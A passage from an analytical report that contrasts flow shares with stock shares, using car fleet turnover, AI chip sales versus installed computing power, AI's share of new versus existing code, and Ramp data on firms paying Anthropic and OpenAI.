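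They then simulated a ten-year programme that paid $4,000 to anyone who scrapped a car at least five years old and bought a petrol or electric one at least 50% more efficient than the fuel-economy standard required. The programme would replace 12.3 million cars but cut cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by only 0.3% by 2050, at a cost of $613 per tonne.

The turnover equation helps explain the small effect. Few American buyers were choosing electric cars, so the gap between the flow share and the stock share was small, and most of the extra purchases would replace one petrol car with another. The programme is also small relative to the fleet, since 12.3 million vehicles over ten years is about half a percent a year of the roughly 250 million cars and light trucks in the United States.

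Naumov and colleagues found much larger savings, at a lower cost per tonne, when the replacement had to be electric. This requirement makes the flow share 100% for the extra purchases. It also raises the flow share among other buyers, because more electric sales lower prices, encourage companies to build chargers and make the cars familiar. The size of this indirect effect is uncertain because the researchers had little data on how the market responds and had to assume some of the values.

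Real programmes may also only change the timing of purchases. In 2009 the US government spent $3 billion over eight weeks to replace 680,000 cars. Naumov and colleagues cite estimates that 370,000 of these sales would not have happened otherwise, that sales fell after the programme ended, and that more than half of the money went to households that would probably have bought a car within two months anyway. A stock share measured at the end of the eight weeks would have overstated the lasting effect. Norway's tax deadline may also have changed the timing of purchases, though sales in the first half of 2026 were only 2.8% lower than a year earlier.

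### Share of the distance driven

Fuel use and emissions depend on how far people drive each car, and people generally drive newer cars further. Naumov and colleagues therefore gave each age group of cars in their model its own annual mileage. Electric cars are newer than average, so their share of the distance driven is probably higher than their share of cars on the road.

About 82% of the 786,000 new cars that Norwegians registered in 2021–25 were electric. If all of those cars are still in the country, about 14% of the older cars are electric. If people drive each of the newer cars 1.5 times as far in a year as each older one, electric cars cover about 38% of the total distance, although they make up 32.5% of the cars. If people drive the newer cars twice as far, the figure is 43%. In either case, a forecaster who used the electric share of cars on the road to predict sales of petrol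 and diesel fuel would overestimate them.

This calculation assumes that electric and petrol cars of the same age are driven equally far. People might drive electric cars further because each kilometre costs less, or less far if the electric car is the household's second car. Plug-in hybrids need a further correction because they run partly on petrol. Naumov and colleagues put the electric share at about 55% of the distance these cars cover in the United States. China's 14% includes plug-in hybrids, so the share of distance driven on electricity there could be lower than the share driven by plug-in cars.

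## AI chips: new shipments and installed computing power

The AI computing power that companies buy in a year has been about 120% of what they had at its start, while Norway's annual car sales are about 6% of its fleet. A new chip that captures all sales therefore makes up most of the stock a year later, so confusing flow with stock causes a much smaller error for AI chips than for cars. Assuming that every chip sold is running can cause a larger error.

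### Counting chips

The most complete public count of AI chips sold is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. It covers the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These companies rarely publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it divides reported revenue among chip models, using managers' comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the first quarter of 2025, it attributes about $19.3 billion to the B200 chip, or about 521,000 chips at $37,000 each.

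Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares its model's estimates with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300), excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Estimates for other makers are weaker, especially for Amazon, and most uncertainty ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

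Chips differ greatly in computing power, so the researchers convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so those 521,000 chips add 1.3 million H100e. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15 H100e.

Counting chips and counting H100e can give different growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e. H100e measures only a chip's rated performance. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips' share of useful work may therefore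 be higher than their share of H100e.

### Chips sold and chips running

The database counts chips that suppliers have delivered, whether or not a data center has switched them on, and it does not subtract retired chips. At the end of 2025 the cumulative total was about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The cumulative total would overstate running capacity by 25% in the first case and 67% in the second.

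The installation time is uncertain. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it reported installing chips "within weeks". Nvidia may also record a sale before the chips reach a data center, for instance when it sells to a company that builds servers.

A delay between the sale of chips and their installation matters much more when sales are growing fast. If the total computing power sold grows 3.3-fold a year, a three-month delay means the total sold is 35% above the total running. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, the difference is 7%.

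### Growth and the age of the stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 8, 2026. A later estimate put the total at 20 million at the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier.

Figures for 2026 are less certain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites have about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed total, which implies a world total of about 44 million in July. That may be too high, because the 12 million seems to include sites under construction and the 27% may not. Sales were about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, cumulative sales reached about 31 million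 by the end of June.

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). The title describes a stock, but the researchers fitted the trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow. The difference matters little while sales grow exponentially, but Epoch AI reports that sales growth slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in the stock slows later, so in 2025 the stock tripled while sales were 2.7 times those of 2024.

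The age of the stock follows from its growth. If the total grows by a factor G in a year and nobody retires any chips, the chips more than a year old are last year's total, which is 1/G of today's. The share under a year old is therefore

1 − 1/G

At G = 3.3, the share under one year old is 70%, and the share under two years old is 1 − 1/G², or 91%. Quarterly sales estimates give similar shares. By the end of September 2025, buyers had bought 16.5 million H100e, 70% of it in the previous twelve months and 94% in the previous twenty-four. The 94% is slightly too high because the data leave out some chipmakers' sales before 2024.

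In the turnover equation, 3.3-fold growth is a continuous rate of 119% a year, so the lag K/I is about ten months. Suppose instead that the stock grew only 1.3-fold a year and owners retired chips at a rate of 20% a year. The turnover rate would be 26% + 20% = 46%, and the share of the stock under a year old would be

1 − e^(−0.46) = 37%

The lag would be 26 months. A new chip that took all sales would then make up 37% of the stock after a year, compared with 70% at 3.3-fold growth. Someone who learned during the boom that new chips make up most of the stock within a year would expect them to spread about twice as fast as they actually would.

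### If spending stops growing

The stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed flat, because Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year. If a stock has just tripled to 100 units in a year, buyers added about 67 of those units that year. If spending then stays level, the price trend continues and nobody retires chips, buyers add 87 units in the first year, 113 in the second and 147 in the third, bringing the stock to about 446. Its annual growth slows from 3-fold to 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold and then 1.5-fold.

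Even if spending halved, buyers would add 43 units to the 100 already installed, and the stock would grow by 43%. If owners also retired a fifth of the old chips, it would still grow by 23%. AI developers would have more computing power in both cases, so a forecaster who inferred a decline from the fall in spending would be wrong. But chipmakers depend on the flow of new purchases, so their sales would halve while the installed total was still rising.

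The gain per dollar may also have been larger recently. Using the prices of chips that people bought, Epoch AI finds an increase of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, with constant spending, the stock would reach 199 after one year instead of 187. Spending was still rising fast in 2026, and the biggest cloud companies expected it to grow by around 70% that year.

### Two generations of Nvidia chips

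Nvidia's switch from Hopper to Blackwell shows how closely the stock share can follow the flow share. The table gives each generation's share of the computing power of all makers' chips, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

| Quarter | Sold (million H100e) | Blackwell: share of sales | Blackwell: share of total sold to date | H100 and H200: share of sales | H100 and H200: share of total sold to date |
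|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.9 | 27% | 7% | 36% | 52% |
| Q1 2025 | 2.7 | 48% | 19% | 12% | 41% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.0 | 54% | 27% | 7% | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 3.9 | 58% | 35% | 3% | 26% |

Within a year of its launch, Blackwell's flow share was 1.7 times its stock share. The ratio for Norway's electric cars was still about three after far longer on the market. Using flow share to estimate stock share produces a much larger error for the outgoing chips. The H100 and H200 made up 3% of sales, but their share of the stock was eight times as large.

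Counts of chips in actual data centers show a much older stock. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists about 461,000 Hopper chips but only about 120,000 newer Blackwell chips running on July 1, 2026, in the clusters it could identify. For the main Blackwell systems, which pair the chips with an Nvidia processor, it lists another 309,000 chips that owners were installing and 1.66 million that they had only announced. The index concludes that Hopper is the installed base.

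That conclusion fits the clusters they tracked but probably not the world as a whole. Their Blackwell count is about 4% of the 3 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had already shipped nine months earlier, while their Hopper count is roughly a tenth of all Hopper shipments. Large private companies disclose little, and their newest clusters seem to be the last to appear in public records. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Blackwell chips passed that of the H100 and H200 during the third quarter of 2025, although there were still almost twice as many of the older chips.

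Announcements are an even less direct measure of the installed stock. Treating the 1.66 million announced chips as installed would overstate the running Grace-Blackwell systems by a factor of more than sixteen. Sales figures, by contrast, can understate shipments. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, by mid-2026, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, so the sales figures would put Rubin's share of new shipments at zero.

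### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. To raise their share that much, they must have acquired about 72% of the computing power chipmakers sold in between, so their share of the flow was almost the same as their share of the stock at the end of 2025.

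Shares of chip use differ greatly from shares of ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025: 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together they used about 38% of the 16 million H100e running. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a table of ownership would show almost none for them. Google had about 4 million H100e running, but much of it served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Using Google's total for DeepMind would therefore give a figure about 2.5 times the lab's actual use.

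Rental also lets a developer's share of the computing power in use jump without any new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e. That equals a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but the deal added nothing to the world's stock. A forecast of what one developer can train has to account for its rental contracts as well as chip sales.

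### How long chips last

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, partly because there is no consensus on how long they last. It gives a likely range of three to six years. The faster sales grow, the less a chip's lifespan affects the stock. If every chip lasts exactly L years, the stock equals total sales over the last L years. When sales grow by a factor of G each year, a six-year life gives a stock 1 + 1/G³ times as large as a three-year life.

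| Sales growth per year | Share of stock under a year old, 3-year life | Share of stock under a year old, 6-year life | Extra stock if chips last 6 years instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 72% | 70% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold | 64% | 60% | 6% |
| 1.3-fold | 42% | 29% | 46% |
| None | 33% | 17% | 100% |

During the boom, chip lifespan barely affects total installed computing power because so few chips are old. It would matter a great deal after a slowdown, when the chips bought in 2024–26 reached the end of their lives and buyers had to replace them just to keep the total from shrinking.

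Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips stay in wide use after that, for instance to run finished models. Forecasts of frontier training should probably use the shorter life, and forecasts of how many people AI can serve the longer one.

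Economic pressures can delay or hasten the retirement of old chips. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which gives owners a reason to keep old ones running. But the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, so an owner who can't get more electricity might scrap working A100s to free up power for newer chips.

### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

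AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems become superhuman within a few years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement on chip supply, estimated that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. Its starting estimate was close to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which show 9.6 million sold by the end of March 2025.

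Dean calculated the growth rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in production. The result is the growth rate for the flow of computing power from new chips, but Dean applied it to the stock. As with Epoch AI's 3.3-fold figure, this works as long as growth stays roughly exponential.

The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are projections that assume sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and the last column assumes that installation takes three months.

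| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Sold to date | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | 49 (projected) | 39 (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 | 123 (projected) | 98 (projected) |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close whichever measure is used, but two errors partly offset each other. Dean overestimated how many chips existed at the end of 2024 and underestimated 2025 sales, putting them at 11 million H100e instead of about 13 million. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, the total must now grow 2.2-fold a year if it counts chips sold, 2.5-fold if it counts chips running after a three-month delay, and 2.9-fold if the delay is six months. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will pass 100 million by then, but the total running will fall just short with a three-month delay and well short with a six-month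 one. If Liang's figures do imply a total of 44 million for July 2026, it had already passed Dean's figure for the end of that year.

Dean also expected the leading developer's share of the world's computing power to grow 1.5-fold a year from about 5% at the end of 2024, which implies about 8% a year later. OpenAI's share was slightly higher than that, at 9% of chips sold and 11% of chips running. These results are weak evidence for the scenario's more dramatic claims, because Dean based the supply forecast on chip factories and company spending, largely independently of the scenario's assumptions about AI's abilities.

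### Limits on chip sales

An export ban stops new chips from arriving but does not take away those a country already has. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions that met the rules, and the government banned those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it sold from February 2024 until the government restricted it too in April 2025. The government partly loosened the rules later that year.

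Nvidia's quarterly sales of H20 chips fell from about 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third, according to Epoch AI. This flow measure fell 95% in six months. But Nvidia had already sold almost 1.5 million H20s by the end of June, and the export restriction did not stop their owners from using them.

A ban on chip exports to a country can quickly cut its share of the world's computing power if everyone else keeps buying. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If China added no chips for a year while the world total tripled, its share would fall from 10% to about 3%. If the total grew only 1.3-fold, its share would be almost 8%. Export limits therefore reduce a country's share most when the world total is growing fastest.

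The limits did not stop all additions. Huawei sold about 132,000 H100e of chips in each quarter of 2025, more than twice what the H20 had added in its best quarter. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of that year, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. Dean adds that Chinese companies probably also use many chips in Malaysia and Singapore, which a count of chips inside China would exclude.

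The same reasoning applies to proposals for a worldwide cap or pause on sales. A halt at the end of 2024 would have frozen cumulative sales at about 7 million H100e, and a halt a year later at about 20 million. After the second halt, running capacity would still have risen from 12–16 million to about 20 million as data centers installed chips they had already bought.

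## Software code: AI's share of new code and of existing code

Most of the AI computing power in use in 2025 was less than a year old, but a large company may still run code its engineers wrote many years ago. AI's share of new code can therefore be several times its share of all the code in use. Google has repeatedly published AI's share of its new code, and some reporters have presented that figure as AI's share of all Google's code.

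### Google's share of new code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Six months later, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure. That same month, Pichai argued that the measure was no longer relevant, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, which also reports that the company now tracks productivity and quality.

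Google counts code that AI generates and engineers then review and accept, so the figure is a flow share. The definition is somewhat loose. In a June 2025 podcast that Amplenote quotes, Pichai described the figure, then about 30%, as code that "uses AI-generated suggestions", which could include code that a person mostly typed. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the work AI did, since an engineer may spend longer specifying and checking code than typing it would have taken.

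Two early reports presented AI's share of Google's new code (a flow) as its share of all Google's code (a stock). McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, makes this mistake in the headline but gives the figure correctly in the article. Al-Sibai, in *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*, makes it in the headline and again in the text, just before quoting Pichai on new code.

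Other companies' shares differ. Snap reported 65% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest figure it gives comes from a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. This definition is broader than Google's.

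### AI's share of all Google's code

In a codebase, retirements are the lines that engineers delete or rewrite. If the code grows 10% a year and engineers replace 10% of its lines, the turnover rate is 20%, and about half of today's lines will remain after seven years. Old lines stay in use until someone replaces them, and so do any security flaws they contain.

Google's announcements give the flow share but not the turnover rate, so any estimate of the stock share has to assume one. The table assumes AI's share of new code rose in a straight line from zero in October 2023 to 25% a year later, then followed Google's figures. The last column assumes the share stays at 75%.

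| Turnover rate | AI's share of all code, October 2024 | April 2026 | Time from April 2026 until AI has written half of all code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 10 years |
| 20% | 2% | 14% | 4.5 years |
| 40% | 4% | 24% | 1.8 years |
| 80% | 8% | 38% | 6 months |

At 20% turnover, reading the 25% in the 2024 headlines as AI's share of all Google's code would overestimate that share about elevenfold. Reading the 75% from April 2026 the same way would overestimate it fivefold.

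The turnover rate may also have risen as AI's share of new code grew. Suppose the rate was 20% a year in October 2024, when people wrote three-quarters of new code, and that people have since written as much code by hand each year as they did then. For AI's share of new code to reach 75%, total additions must have tripled, to 60% of the codebase a year. AI's share of existing code in April 2026 would then be about 20%, not 14%. If AI mostly replaced typing that engineers would otherwise have done, 14% is the better estimate.

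New code might also have a shorter life than old code, because engineers are still changing the features it belongs to. If they deleted or rewrote 30% of AI-written lines a year and 10% of the others, the 14% would fall to about 12%.

### Rewriting by AI agents

AI could raise the turnover rate much more by rewriting old code. Google completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by having AI models refactor the code (restructure it without changing what it does).

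If agents sped up all rewriting as much as in the Chrome example, the codebase with 20% turnover would go from replacing 10% of its lines a year to replacing 80%, and its turnover rate would rise to 90%. With the flow share still at 75%, AI's share of all the code would rise from 14% to 50% in a year, compared with 25% without the extra rewriting.

That is close to an upper limit, because companies choose projects that suit AI for their first large rewrites and engineers would have to check far more code than they do now. Rewriting also raises AI's share of the codebase without adding features, so a company whose agents had rewritten half its code could have a high stock share and software that does exactly what it did before.

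### AI-written functions on GitHub

Companies' own figures are hard to check, so Daniotti et al. (2026) estimated AI's share directly from public code. They collected more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) that 160,097 developers made from 2019 to 2024 to open-source Python projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software. The developers came from the United States, China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

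The researchers trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human-written ones. The human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description, so that the two functions did roughly the same job. On functions it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

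By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The shares in China and Russia were lower still. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

The paper's abstract describes the US figure as a share of "Python functions in the US", which is easy to misread as a share of all existing functions. If the share of new functions rose steadily from zero in mid-2022 and these projects had a turnover rate of 20%, AI had written only about 6% of all their functions by the end of 2024.

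Daniotti et al. then compared each developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use. An increase from no AI use to 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits. The increase in commits was 6.2% for senior developers and not statistically significant for early-career developers, although the early-career developers used AI more. The researchers think experienced developers may be quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code.

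Multiplying the 3.6% increase in commits by annual US spending on coding work gives a value of $23–38 billion a year, assuming each extra commit is worth as much as an average one. The 3.6% is probably too low, because errors in classifying functions bias the estimate toward zero.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI from lines of code to finished software. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used its coding tools. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; synchronous agents, such as Claude Code, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and asynchronous agents, which work on a task alone.

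The researchers used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier, then compared how each one's weekly output changed from its previous average. They took the comparison group from the year before because many people who seemed not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately. The main estimates cover weeks 21–30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed.

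The table shows the increase at each stage of production. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users. The last column shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
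| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

These are averages of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Synchronous agents raised commits most among the least active quarter of developers, by 217%, compared with 62% among the most active quarter. The total volume of code therefore probably grew less than the averages suggest.

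Even autocomplete's estimated effect, 36%, is ten times the 3.6% that Daniotti et al. found for roughly the same period. Part of the gap may arise because people adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a software-packaging tool that involves no AI. Commits were still 23% higher months after adoption, though Docker may itself make developers more productive. The effect of synchronous agents is much too large to be explained by when people adopt them. The test leaves more doubt about autocomplete, but earlier randomized experiments found a gain of about 26%, which is closer to 36% than to 3.6%.

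### The weak-link argument

Demirer and colleagues use the weak-link argument from economics to explain why 17 times as many lines of code would lead to only 30% more releases. The argument is that the production steps nobody has sped up limit total output. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, combine it with the rest of the program, and test and publish the result. In the economist Charles Jones's version of the argument, if writing code is 30% of the cost of software and AI makes it free, output can grow to at most 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, times its original level, an increase of 43%.

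How tightly the limit binds depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next step. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. Above one, plentiful code can largely replace the missing effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor

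G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output at a stage rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues found that σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 best reproduced the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code.

With these values, the predicted gains from the 228% increase in lines are 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases, close to the measured gains. Even an infinite number of lines would raise files by only 59% and releases by about 9%.

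Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified. It gives every stage the same two values, fits them to five numbers, and assumes that developers don't shift their time from writing code to reviewing it. It also predicts much smaller gains from synchronous agents than the study measured. The researchers attribute this gap to agents also helping directly with later stages, so the elasticity of 0.25 shouldn't be read as a fixed limit on what AI can add.

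The pattern also holds for individual tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code opened 146% more pull requests but published only 29% more releases. Developers could inflate the counts at earlier stages by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but Demirer and colleagues found that average lines per commit did not fall after adoption. The steepest drop is the first, from lines of code to files, as the model predicts when σ is below one. Agents tend to write wordy code, which probably exaggerates that drop.

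The weak-link argument implies that estimates of the amount of useful software need to account for how much of the extra code reaches users, as well as for turnover. Forecasters need a similar correction when they use the share of code that AI writes at a lab to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

### New apps and the people who use them

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the effect in four software marketplaces. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. After a long decline, monthly releases on Google Play recovered from 42,000 to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

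Total use did not grow with the number of apps. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat for Apple and Google, and falling for Chrome extensions, as they had been before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the additional apps did not meet people's needs better, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of new apps that found at least a small audience rose by a third. And if people switched from one app to another that suited them better, total use would not change.

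The flat totals may also reflect slow discovery, which the researchers say their data can't rule out. Agentic coding tools had been widely available for little more than a year when the data ended. New apps compete for limited attention, and developers usually need several rounds of feedback before an app is good enough to spread. A three-month window would miss an app that became popular in its second year.

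The tools have also improved since the study. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. All the adopters in the study started by the end of 2025. If later agents also review, test and publish code, the gap between lines of code and releases should narrow.

Much of the software that AI helps to write never appears in an app store or a public project. The study leaves out programs that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. Even for asynchronous agents, which leave clear traces in public code, the researchers could identify only 24% of the users of GitHub's own agent. Counting new apps also misses improvements to existing ones. If the Chrome team finishes its two-year project in three months, the number of new apps will not change.

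## Business software: first purchases, subscriptions and updates

Most companies buy more software than they write, and they pay for much of it by subscription. Subscriptions make flow and stock harder to tell apart, because customers keep paying for something they already use. A supplier's monthly revenue is a flow of money, but it mostly reflects the supplier's stock of subscribers. The number of firms that start paying in a month corresponds to new-car sales, and churn, the share of customers that stop paying in a month, corresponds to scrappage.

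Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes figures that allow estimates of both. Its Ramp AI Index counts a firm as an AI adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. Ramp says the index covered more than 85,000 American firms by autumn 2026.

### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

In February 2026 Anthropic won about 70% of the first-time AI buyers that chose between it and OpenAI, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. But in January 35.9% of firms paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Anthropic therefore had 35% of the two companies' combined customer count, and reading the 70% as a stock share would double that figure.

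The table starts in October 2025, covered in Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and ends in October 2026, covered in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

| Month | Method | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Paying for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Original | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | Original | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
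| February | Original | 24.4% | about 35% | 47.6% |
| March | Original | 30.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% |
| April | Original | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| April | Revised | 38.5% | 39.6% | |
| May | Revised | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
| July | Revised | 43.5% | 39.7% | |
| September | Revised | 43.8% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| October | Revised | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains that the company changed its method in June to capture more enterprise spending. The revised April figures can be calculated from the May figures and the changes since April, both of which are in that release. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April under the original method, but in May under the revised one, which still had OpenAI slightly ahead in April.

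The revision raised OpenAI's April figure by 7.3 points and Anthropic's by 4.1. This supports part of OpenAI's earlier objection, reported in Axios's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, that its large deals were not ones "where customers pay with a credit card". The missing data may also explain the sudden drop that Ramp reported in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April, twice what it would have lost from its usual churn with no new customers. Some of the firms that seemed to leave may have moved to contracts that Ramp wasn't capturing.

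### Why the crossing took months

Both suppliers lost about 4% of their customers a month early in the year, according to Ramp, and the number of firms paying for AI was growing by nearly 2% a month. If every firm paid exactly one of the two suppliers, the turnover rate would be about 5.7% a month, or 68% a year. The short equation then predicts that Anthropic's share, which was 35% in January, would pass 50% in about ten months if its flow share were 70%. At the turnover rate of Norway's cars, this would take nine years.

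High turnover therefore explains why the change took months rather than years, but not why it took three or four months instead of ten. Most of that difference comes from firms that added a second supplier and kept paying the first. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all firms paid both, up from 8% a year earlier.

The short equation assumes that the old and new shares add up to 100%. Here they don't. Of the firms that paid at least one of the two suppliers in January, about 90% paid OpenAI and about 50% paid Anthropic. Anthropic could gain customers without OpenAI losing any, and without waiting for a contract to end. A better equation for the share of all firms that pay Anthropic, a, is

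monthly change in a = n + m − c·a

Here n is the percentage of all firms that are new to AI and choose Anthropic that month, m is the percentage that already pay for AI and add Anthropic, and c is churn as a share of Anthropic's customers.

In February the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by 4.9 points. About 0.8% of all firms stopped paying it that month, so about 5.7% must have started. The share of firms paying for any AI rose by only 0.8 points, and if no more than 4% of AI buyers stopped paying, at most 2.7% of firms started buying AI. If Anthropic won 70% of those, they would account for 1.9 of the 5.7 points. The other 3.8 points, two-thirds of the total, would be firms that already paid another AI supplier, or about one in seven of the firms that were paying for AI but not for Anthropic.

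So the 70% was an accurate flow share for only a third of the flow. OpenAI's additions in February were about 0.9 points, so Anthropic won about 86% of all new subscriptions the two companies sold. If the short equation counts subscriptions instead of firms, and uses this flow share and the matching turnover rate of 12% a month, it puts the crossing about three months after January. This isn't a strong test, since it amounts to extending February's trend, but it shows that the equation failed because of its inputs.

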